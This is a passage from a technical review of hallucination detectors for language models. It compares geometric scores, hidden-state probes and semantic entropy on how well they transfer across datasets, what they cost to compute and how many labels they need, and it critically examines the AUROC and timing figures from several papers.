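|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| A word of doubt, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
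| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Response repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The scores respond most strongly to changes that a reader would notice without knowing the answer. In the last two rows, though, they may be responding to length, since repetition makes a response longer and truncation makes it shorter. The maximum matrix entropy is the logarithm of the number of tokens, so entropy tends to rise with length. The Attention Score tends to fall, because a token usually attends less to itself when there are more earlier tokens to attend to. The Hidden Score averages over tokens and follows the same pattern as the Attention Score here. Length could therefore produce all six results, including the reversed ones.

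The high AUROCs for answers to a different question may also depend on how the responses were written. Each response quotes a question before answering it, so only a relevant response repeats the prompt word for word. Repeated text adds little spread among the hidden states, which would give relevant responses a lower Hidden Score. Real answers seldom quote the question in full, so the scores may be much worse at detecting irrelevant answers in practice.

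### Perturbation normalization

To remove the differences between domains, Yeats and colleagues compare each answer with altered copies of itself. They locate the number in the response and make six copies in which it is higher or lower by 1, 2 or 5. They compute the score f for the original and for every copy, at the same layer, and then take

normalized score = (f(original) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the six copies' scores. Suppose the original scores 2.0 and the copies score 2.3 three times and 2.5 three times. Their mean is 2.4 and their standard deviation 0.1, so the normalized score is −4. In a domain where all seven scores are ten points higher, the result is still −4. A right answer should score below its altered copies, while a wrong answer has no reason to.

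For the smallest numerical errors, the pooled AUROC of the Hidden Score rises from 0.56 to 0.96 and that of the Attention Score from 0.55 to 0.89. Matrix entropy also reaches 0.96. Correct answers from all three domains now have similar scores, so a single threshold could work for all of them.

Removing the differences between domains can explain only part of this gain, because it should bring the pooled AUROC only to roughly the within-domain average, which is 0.68 for the Hidden Score on these errors. The rest probably comes from comparing answers to the same question, which also removes differences between questions. The method now tests whether the model's internal state distinguishes the given number from neighbouring ones.

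That test is easy to set up for numbers. For a name or an explanation, someone would first have to choose the alternatives, and a poor choice could make a right answer look ordinary or a wrong one look special. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer in ordinary text, but they tested the method only on one model and on responses from a fixed template. The method also requires six more passes through the model for every answer.

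### Probes on other question-answering datasets

Kossen and colleagues introduced the semantic entropy probe in 2024 and described it as robust and light on compute. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not transfer better than a correctness probe. An advantage was plausible because uncertainty might look similar in the hidden states whatever the topic. They trained probes on one of their four datasets and tested them on the others. Compared with same-dataset tests, AUROC fell by an average of 11.7 per cent for the semantic entropy probe, 10.2 per cent for SAPLMA and 8.6 per cent for their own ICR Probe.

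Full semantic entropy needs no training answers, so it is a useful reference for the transferred probes. In the table, "other datasets" is the average over three ICR Probes, each trained on a dataset other than the test dataset.

| Model | Test dataset | ICR Probe, same dataset | ICR Probe, other datasets | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 0.800 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
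| | SQuAD | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.690 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.768 | 0.664 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.746 |
| | SQuAD | 0.763 | 0.690 | 0.733 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.798 | 0.720 | 0.734 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.596 | 0.721 |

The ICR Probe beat semantic entropy in every same-dataset test, but after transfer it scored lower in 16 of 24 cases. On average, it trailed by 2.1 points with Qwen and 4.8 with Llama. Most of this gap comes from TriviaQA, where semantic entropy led by 9 points with Qwen and 12 with Llama. On the other three datasets, the two methods were level when tested with Qwen, and semantic entropy led by about 2 points with Llama.

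Even perplexity beats all the transferred probes on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.697 for Qwen and 0.701 for Llama. Two of the Llama probes score 0.566 and 0.593 on that dataset, although Zhang and colleagues say that the transferred AUROCs all exceed 0.6.

Some of the better transfers may involve closely related data. HaluEval's question-answering items use questions from HotpotQA, and the probes trained on HotpotQA do best on HaluEval. With Llama, such a probe reaches 0.778 on HaluEval, compared with 0.760 for a probe trained on HaluEval. Questions from an unrelated source would be a harder test.

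The probes do worse on datasets they were not fitted on, but the Attention Score still falls below the transferred ICR Probe in all 24 cases, by 2 to 26 points. The Attention Score avoids overfitting, but this helps little because it ranks answers poorly on every dataset.

### Geometric features and full hidden states in the same probe

A probe might fail on a new dataset because of its input rather than because it was trained. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Signals to Transfer* by giving 19 kinds of internal signal to the same linear probe. They used seven datasets in three answer formats: short answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes or no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge). Each dataset supplied about 1,000 answers, 80 per cent of them for training.

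The table shows some of the results. "Lookback ratio" compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer generated so far. "Internal Variance" consists of three numbers: the log-determinant across layers, the circular variance across layers and the token entropy. The same-dataset column averages over five models, while the other two are for Qwen3-8B, so small differences between the columns mean little.

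| Input to the linear probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's final hidden state | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Log-determinant across layers | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Circular variance across layers | 0.515 | 0.613 | 0.584 |
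| CoE-R | 0.551 | 0.553 | 0.474 |
| CoE-C | 0.535 | 0.494 | 0.511 |

Probes on full hidden states transfer fairly well between datasets with the same answer format but perform much worse when the format changes. The last token of a multiple-choice answer may be a letter, while the last token of a short answer may be part of a name, so the hidden states probably differ in many ways unrelated to correctness.

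Internal Variance transfers much better. It trails the probe on the final hidden state by 3 points within a format but beats it by 14 points across formats. This gives some support to the idea that compact measures of spread transfer better than raw hidden states, although Internal Variance is still a probe that learns from labels. The same group designed the measures of spread for SIVR, which is another reason for an independent test. With Gemma-3-12B, several compact features again kept more of their accuracy than hidden states did, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably.

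With Qwen3-8B, small neural network probes detected hallucinations better than linear probes from some weak features in same-dataset tests, but generally did worse after transfer. Neural networks have more capacity to learn details of the training dataset.

The log-determinant does much better on new datasets than on the one used for training. A linear probe with only one input can do little except keep the order of the scores or reverse it. If a score reaches 0.70 in the right direction, a probe that learns the wrong direction gets 0.30, so an average over several datasets depends mostly on how often the direction was right. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, and they warn against reading the higher transfer results as an improvement in the feature. Training-free scores can also rank answers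 in reverse, as CoE-R did on SciQ.

### Reversed rankings and thresholds without labels

Full hidden states can also produce reversed rankings after transfer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe on each of six datasets and tested it on all of them, using Llama-3.3-70B. The probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.804 there but only 0.481 to 0.595 on the other five. Testing on HaluBench gave more extreme results:

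| Training dataset | AUROC on its own test answers | AUROC on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.725 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Legal questions | 0.478 | 0.346 |
| MedHallu | 0.401 | 0.327 |
| RAGTruth | 0.437 | 0.307 |

The last three probes rank HaluBench's answers backwards, and reversing their scores would give AUROCs between 0.654 and 0.693. They also score below 0.5 on their own test answers, so they had learned nothing useful to transfer. Only the HaluBench probe does well on its own test answers and much worse when transferred.

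The HaluEval probe scores a respectable 0.725 on HaluBench, but most of HaluBench's items come from HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu cite this as transfer between benchmarks of the same kind, although they classify the two as different kinds. The probe also scores only 0.640 on HaluEval itself, far below the 0.96 in their main results. These inconsistencies make the exact figures unreliable, even if the poor transfer from HaluBench is believable.

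On the five datasets other than HaluBench, INSIDE beats the probe fitted on HaluBench only on legal questions, by 7 points. However, the pairing of answers and the doubtful sampling put INSIDE at a disadvantage in this experiment.

In an earlier paper from the group behind SIVR, *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) tested EigenScore without using labels even to set its threshold. They flagged every statement that scored above the dataset's median. Flagging half the statements at random would give 50 per cent accuracy on average, whatever share of them is false. EigenScore's accuracy averaged 56 per cent on True-False, a collection of short factual statements, but 43 per cent on HaluEval2 and 42 per cent on HELM, two collections of text written by language models.

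The results below 50 per cent suggest that true statements often received high scores, which the set-up may explain. Llama-3.1-8B answered ten times whether each statement was correct, and EigenScore measured how much its answers varied. If the model confidently rejects a false statement all ten times, the statement gets a low score and the rule counts it as true.

A median threshold also assumes that about half the statements are false. If only 20 per cent are, even a perfect ranking gives 70 per cent accuracy, because the threshold flags another 30 per cent that are true.

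IRIS, the new detector in that paper, is a small network trained on the model's hidden states as it checks a statement, with the model's stated confidence as the label. When the researchers moved it between six subsets of the data, its accuracy changed by between −10 and +6 points. It still beat EigenScore by 13 to 29 points on the same subsets. Much of that margin could arise because EigenScore's ranking is reversed on this data. On text written by the Falcon model, for example, EigenScore's accuracy was 38 per cent. Reversing its decisions would give 62 per cent, which is within the range of the transferred IRIS probes.

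### Training-free scores against transferred probes

The second half of *From Signals to Transfer* gives the most direct comparison. Srey and colleagues trained probes on roughly 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in long texts. The texts described people, artworks, books, cities and other subjects, and GPT-5.4-Mini labelled each claim. EigenScore and semantic entropy used five samples per query. The table gives average AUROCs over eight domains.

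| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.614 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |
| Token entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on the lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Probe on Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |

EigenScore beats the transferred probe on the final hidden state by 6.3 points with Llama and 0.7 with Qwen, but trails it by 3.3 with Gemma. Each average has a standard error of about one point, so the lead with Llama is unlikely to be due to chance. However, this probe is a weak baseline, because raw hidden states had already transferred badly between answer formats. The Internal Variance probe beats EigenScore with all three models, by 3.7 to 9.7 points.

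Training the probe on claims instead of short answers changes the results only a little. Srey and colleagues also trained a probe on the final hidden state, using 256 labelled claims from biographies, and tested it on the same eight domains. EigenScore scores 5.2 points higher than this probe with Llama, but 3.5 points lower with Qwen and 4.0 points lower with Gemma.

Token entropy is a stronger label-free method here than EigenScore. With every model, it either beats the Internal Variance probe or comes within 1.5 points of it, and it needs no extra samples. Token entropy is also one of that probe's three inputs, so the other two, both measures of spread, may add little on these claims. Semantic entropy beats the final-hidden-state probe by 4 to 9 points, but beats the Internal Variance probe only with Gemma.

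Two features of the test could affect these margins. In the eight test domains, GPT-5.4-Mini judged the claims without reference documents, so the labels partly depend on what it learned in training. Srey and colleagues may also have drawn the samples for the prompt behind each whole text. All the claims in a text would then share one EigenScore and one semantic entropy, which would lower both methods' detection performance.

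Some probes also still work when their features come from a model other than the one that wrote the text. On claims that Qwen3-8B wrote, Internal Variance scored 0.687 with hidden states from the smaller Qwen3-4B, slightly higher than with Qwen3-8B's own, and 0.643 with those from Gemma-3-12B. The lookback ratio was much less dependable, scoring 0.659 with Qwen3-4B and 0.441 with Gemma.

Two other results favour a geometric formula over a transferred probe, but both formulas used labels. On HaluEval, the raw ICR Score at its best layer beats the average transferred ICR Probe by 1.0 point with Qwen and apparently by 0.9 with Llama. In the linear-probe tests, the log-determinant across layers beats the final hidden state by 5.8 points on new formats but trails it by 7.5 points within a format. Labels determined the log-determinant's direction, and Srey and colleagues also passed scores of this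 kind through a learned correction.

EigenScore with Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case of a training-free geometric score beating a working transferred probe, by 6.3 points. No geometric score beats the best transferred probe in any of these tests. Semantic entropy does on TriviaQA, leading the best transferred ICR Probe by 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Llama.

All of these margins come from ranking answers within one dataset or subject at a time. Yeats and colleagues pooled domains but tested no probes, and the probe transfer tests scored each dataset separately. A fair test of a single threshold would pool answers from several new datasets and score them all with both kinds of detector, without using labels from those datasets to choose the layer, direction or threshold.

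## The cost in computation and labels

A detector that ranks answers slightly worse than others can still be the better choice if it needs much less computation or far fewer labels. The computation has to be repeated for every question, while labels mostly have to be collected only once, although moving to new data can require a new set.

### Counting operations

For each token it generates, a model uses nearly all of its N parameters once, each in one multiplication and one addition. Generating T tokens therefore takes about 2NT operations. This estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which matter mainly for long texts.

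Li and colleagues measured costs with Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3.2 billion parameters. The five extra samples for each question totaled 224 tokens on average. Generating them took 2 × 3.2 billion × 224, or about 1.4 trillion, operations. EigenScore then averages the hidden states of each sample, compares the five averages and computes the determinant. Each hidden state has 3,072 coordinates, so these steps add less than a million operations.

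The Hidden Score uses a larger matrix, with one row per token. For a 400-token prompt and a 20-token answer, it takes about 1.1 billion operations per layer, which is still less than a fifth of the computation needed to generate one token. The table compares the detectors for a system that has kept the hidden states of the original answer.

| Detector | Extra tokens generated | Extra operations per question |
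|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe on one hidden state | 0 | 6 thousand |
| SAPLMA, layers of 256 and 128 units | 0 | 1.6 million |
| Hidden Score, one layer, 420 tokens | 0 | 1.1 billion |
| EigenScore, five samples | 224 | 1.4 trillion |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 224 | 1.4 trillion, plus up to 1.3 trillion for the entailment model |

The entailment figure assumes a model of about 355 million parameters that reads all ten pairs of samples in both directions.

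If the system has not kept the hidden states, it has to run the prompt and answer through the model again. For 420 tokens, that takes 2.7 trillion operations, more than generating the five samples. But the second pass is much faster than sampling, because a GPU can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, while it has to generate new tokens one at a time and read the model's weights from memory for each. Operation counts can therefore understate how much time a single-pass detector saves.

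### Measured times

Li and colleagues timed their detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets (ARC-Challenge, CoQA, GSM8K and MBPP), using one NVIDIA H800 GPU. The table shows averages over the four datasets. The last column covers only the final scoring step, once the samples or hidden states are available.

| Detector | Extra tokens per question | Seconds per 100 questions | Scoring time per question (ms) |
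|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| SAR | 224 | 5.1 | 55.89 |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 10.9 | 0.05 |
| MIND | 0 | 84.3 | 4.38 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 | 0.20 |
| EigenScore | 224 | 433.7 | 7.54 |
| Lexical similarity | 224 | 435.3 | 5.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 224 | 441.1 | 50.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 224 | 443.8 | 74.02 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 224 | 452.9 | 0.87 |

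EigenScore takes 94 times as long as SAPLMA and only 2 per cent less time than semantic entropy. It replaces semantic entropy's entailment model with a determinant, which saves about 66 milliseconds of scoring per question, but generating the samples still takes more than four seconds. Avoiding the extra samples, as SAPLMA does, saves far more time.

The times also fit the prediction that computation grows with the amount of generated text. If perplexity's 4.5 seconds is a fixed overhead, each extra token adds 2.0 seconds per 100 questions for stated confidence, 2.5 for self-evaluation and 1.9 for EigenScore.

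SAR is the exception because its reported 5.1 seconds can't include generating its samples. It weights each sample's uncertainty by how closely the sample's meaning matches the others, so it needs the same five samples as EigenScore. The run probably read them from a cache, and generating them would bring the time close to 440 seconds. SAR also has the highest AUROC in the same table, 0.848, so anyone choosing a detector from that table would think the most accurate method is also one of the fastest.

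### The cost of the first answer

The 94-fold gap between EigenScore and SAPLMA excludes the time needed to generate the answer being checked. If generating that answer takes as long as generating each extra sample, it adds about 87 seconds per 100 questions. The totals become 91 seconds with SAPLMA and 520 with EigenScore, a ratio of 5.7. In general, a system that draws K extra samples of the same length as the answer takes about K + 1 times as long as one that draws none. With the ten samples that Chen and colleagues used for EigenScore, the ratio would be about 11.

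MIND's total time of 84.3 seconds supports the estimate of 87 seconds. MIND generates no extra text, and Li and colleagues report that its own fitting and scoring take 0.5 seconds, so the remaining 83.8 seconds may be the time needed to generate the original answers. SAPLMA also uses hidden states from the original answers, so it would be inconsistent to count this time only for MIND.

Elapsed time also depends on how the system schedules its work. In the EigenScore run, the GPU performed about 0.3 trillion operations a second, far below the hundreds of trillions an H800 can reach. This suggests that it generated the answers one at a time or in very small batches. Generating the five samples together would take the same number of operations but much less time, because each time the GPU read the weights, it could use them for all five. A busy server that already processes many users' questions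 together would have less idle capacity, so the extra samples would slow it more.

The 452.9 seconds for the semantic entropy probe need a different correction, because the probe uses repeated samples only in training. Training on 1,000 questions takes as many extra samples as running full semantic entropy on 1,000 questions, but each later question needs almost no extra computation. Including the training samples in the time per 100 questions makes the probe look slow no matter how long it is used.

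### The claimed speed-ups of 45 and 450 times

Sriramanan and colleagues claim that their scores run up to 45 and 450 times faster than other detectors. In their tests with Llama-2-7B on FAVA, using one NVIDIA A5000 GPU, the Attention Score took an average of 0.22 seconds per passage and the Hidden Score took 2.72 seconds.

| Rival detector | Seconds per passage | Multiple of Attention Score's time | Multiple of Hidden Score's time |
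|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether the passage is true | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2 fine-tuned to mark errors | 9.71 | 44 | 3.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 75.87 | 345 | 28 |
| EigenScore | 97.64 | 444 | 36 |

The headline speed-ups, 45-fold over a fine-tuned language model and 450-fold over EigenScore, are both for the Attention Score, which does not use hidden states. The Hidden Score is only 36 times faster than EigenScore.

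The Hidden Score's time covers all 32 layers, but a deployed detector would need only one. If the pass through the model accounts for most of the Attention Score's 0.22 seconds, a Hidden Score from one layer would take about 0.3 seconds in total. The code could also skip the slower computation of every singular value, because the formula needs only a determinant.

The reported advantage also depends on the number of samples. Sriramanan and colleagues used 20 extra responses per passage in their accuracy tests. If they used the same number in the timing test, each response took about 4.9 seconds, and using ten would halve the advantage. Including the original passage, at 4.9 seconds, in each method's time would reduce the advantage more. Generating and checking a passage would then take 20 times as long with EigenScore as with the Attention Score, and 13 times as long as with the Hidden Score.

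The timing comparison does not include a supervised probe. A probe can use hidden states from the same pass through the model, and it needs less additional computation than the Hidden Score. The measured speed-ups therefore come from using a single pass instead of sampling, and a probe would have the same advantage. Token entropy, which also needs no training, took 0.23 seconds.

### Times measured on stored hidden states

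Hussain and Kantarcioglu's times for Llama-3.3-70B are much harder to compare with sampling because they leave out the pass through the model. They report 111 milliseconds per answer for SAPLMA, 222 for HalluShift and 1,191 for their own probe, DRIFT, all measured with the hidden states already in memory. They give the shared time for extracting the states as 9.6 milliseconds per answer, but this is just their 15.6 seconds of loading time divided by the 1,634 TruthfulQA answers.

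Even the times for the detectors themselves seem to be mostly overhead. SAPLMA is a logistic probe in this study and needs about 16,000 operations to score an answer, which should take far less than a millisecond. The larger SAPLMA network tested by Li and colleagues took 0.76 milliseconds. HalluShift took twice as long as SAPLMA, though it computes just one cosine similarity. These times are therefore not evidence that one formula is inherently slower than another. DRIFT used 4.2 gigabytes of memory, against 0.6 for SAPLMA, which is easier to explain because DRIFT compares hidden states from several layers.

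Hussain and Kantarcioglu also class log-probability as needing more computation than the probes because it requires the full model at test time. But a probe needs the same model to produce hidden states for a new answer. Generating an answer produces both the hidden states and the log-probabilities, so the apparent difference arises because the experiment had stored only the hidden states.

The paper's claim that sampling takes far more computation is right in principle, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper estimates that SelfCheckGPT with ten samples takes ten minutes of GPU time per question. It also calls INSIDE the slowest baseline, at about six hours per dataset, or 43 seconds per item for a dataset of 500. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the ten minutes is the combined time of several GPUs.

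### The claim of 100 times fewer operations

Han and colleagues report that their factuality probes match sampling methods on long answers with up to 100 times fewer operations. If generating the original answer counts toward both totals, sampling ten extra answers of the same length takes at most 11 times as many operations as probing, so a larger ratio requires more extra text or a different way of counting.

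Checking claims one at a time requires more text. With the method of Farquhar and colleagues, an answer with 20 claims can need 300 short answers to questions about those claims. If the original answer has 500 tokens and each short answer has 20, the short answers add 6,000 tokens. Including the original answer, sampling requires generating about 13 times as many tokens as the probe does. Writing and reading the questions would raise the ratio further.

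If we count only the computation used for detection, the ratio depends on how the probe gets its hidden states. Running the 500 tokens through the same model again would take one twelfth as many operations as the 300 short answers. Using a model a tenth of the size would take one 120th as many, and Han and colleagues found that smaller models' hidden states can work. A 100-fold reduction is therefore plausible for the detection step, but the whole system's computation would fall by much less.

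### A probe trained on 60 answers

Probes use less computation than sampling but need labelled answers. Generating 1,000 answers for labelling takes as much computation as drawing five extra samples for each of 200 questions, so a probe saves computation overall after about 200 questions. Labelling can be a much greater burden, since a person spending two minutes on each answer would need about 33 hours to label all 1,000. A language model can label them faster, but the probe is then also trained on that model's mistakes.

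The cost measurements by Li and colleagues also show that SAPLMA can perform worse when labels are scarce. Its AUROC was 0.583 in the timing run, which used at most 60 training answers per dataset and only four of the 17 datasets. In the full benchmark with the same model, it averaged 0.745 across all datasets and 0.725 on those four, so the choice of datasets explains only 2 points of the 16-point drop.

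The test sets were also small, with at most 20 answers each. If half of the 20 are wrong, a random detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.13. Li and colleagues reverse any ranking whose AUROC falls below 0.5, so random scores would average about 0.61 on such sets, which is slightly higher than SAPLMA's 0.583.

The other detectors scored the same small test sets, so their results help separate the effect of the labels from chance differences in the test questions. The full-benchmark column averages only the four datasets from the timing run.

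| Detector | Trained on correctness labels | Timing run | Full benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.583 | 0.725 | −14.2 |
| MIND | yes | 0.629 | 0.725 | −9.6 |
| ICR Probe | yes | 0.532 | 0.585 | −5.3 |
| PRISM | yes | 0.682 | 0.701 | −1.9 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.773 | 0.673 | +10.0 |
| EigenScore | no | 0.731 | 0.656 | +7.5 |
| Lexical similarity | no | 0.768 | 0.698 | +7.0 |
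| Semantic entropy | no | 0.644 | 0.585 | +5.9 |
| SAR | no | 0.848 | 0.704 | +14.4 |

In the timing run, all four trained classifiers did worse and all five label-free detectors did better. The small test sets seem to have been easier than average, which makes the drop in the probes' AUROCs more striking. The probes most likely did worse because they had too few training answers. EigenScore beats SAPLMA by 15 points with 60 answers per dataset, but SAPLMA leads by 7 points on the same four datasets with the full training sets.

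Having only 60 training answers may hurt SAPLMA more than a simpler probe. Its network has about 800,000 weights, and the standard software sets aside a tenth of the answers, here six, to decide when to stop training. A logistic probe with a strong penalty on large weights might work better with so few answers, but the timing run did not include one trained on correctness labels.

### Accuracy as the number of labels grows

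Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 labeled TruthfulQA answers and on the full training set, repeating each test with ten random seeds. DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best AUROC with 250 labels. LT-SVD, a probe that first compresses the hidden states, did not reliably beat chance with fewer than 500.

The number of labels needed varies widely by dataset. On HaluBench, the best single method did about as well with 20 training answers as with the full set, but on RAGTruth, results were still unstable with 400. HaluBench and TruthfulQA consist largely or entirely of prewritten answers, whose wording alone partly predicts the labels, so a probe may need fewer examples there than it would to detect a model's own errors. The 250-label result is encouraging, but a new task may need more labels.

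More labels also can't fully make up for labels of the wrong kind. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared probes trained on short answers with probes trained on long texts. Short answers are much easier to label, and adding more of them improved detection on long texts, but at every training-set size these probes stayed about 10 points behind those trained on long texts. Long texts take more work to label, but their labels transferred better. On TriviaQA's short answers, probes trained on long texts came within 5 points of probes trained on short answers.

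### A geometric score fitted to 200 labelled questions

A geometric score can use labels too. Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, designed one for cases where few labels are available. The method follows the final-layer hidden state from token to token as the model writes. It reduces this path to six numbers, which describe how sharply the path bends, how straight it is overall, how long its steps are and where the sharpest bend occurs. If h is the hidden state and Δh the step from one token to the next, the bend at each point is

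κ = ‖Δh₂ − Δh₁‖ / [½(‖Δh₁‖ + ‖Δh₂‖)]²

Two steps of length one give 0 if they point in the same direction and 1.41 if they are at right angles. The method then estimates where the paths of correct answers are most concentrated and draws a curve, called a density ridge, along the crest of that region. A new question's risk score is the average distance of its sampled answers from the ridge.

Shamsi used 200 labelled questions with five generations each and tested on 60 questions. The ridge score reached AUROCs between 0.934 and 1.000 in seven combinations of model and dataset, some with questions about images. With Mistral-7B on HaluEval's question-answering items, it scored 0.971, compared with 0.913 for the log-probability of the answer. Shamsi lists semantic entropy for only one combination, where it scored 0.740 and the ridge score 1.000.

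These margins are probably too large. The version of the ridge score changes from one combination to another, and picking the best of many versions on 60 test questions favours versions that scored well by chance. Some sets also had very few errors. The three AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K (0.994, 0.813 and 0.637) all match multiples of 1/171, as expected if only three of the 60 answers were wrong (3 × 57 = 171). Shamsi also kept only questions with several correct generations, which would exclude many questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

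Shamsi tested only one number of labelled questions and reported no results for a supervised probe, so the study does not establish that the ridge score works better than a probe when labels are scarce. The score also needs labelled answers for set-up, as a probe does, and repeated sampling in use, with five generations for every new question.

### Labels for training-free scores

A training-free score may still need labels. Sriramanan and colleagues found that the Attention Score's accuracy varies widely between layers, so an operator may need labelled answers to choose a good one. Setting an alarm threshold also takes labels. Suppose an operator wants to flag only 5 per cent of correct answers and sets the threshold using 100 answers known to be correct. The actual false-alarm rate will typically differ from the target by about 2 percentage points. With 25 correct answers, the typical error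 is more than 4 points, so the alarm could easily flag almost no correct answers or nearly a tenth of them.

A fixed formula therefore saves the most labelling when the operator only needs to rank answers, for example to decide which ones a person should check first. A reliable threshold requires labels for 100 right answers and some wrong ones, which is already a substantial part of the 250 labels that brought the probes close to their best AUROC on TruthfulQA.
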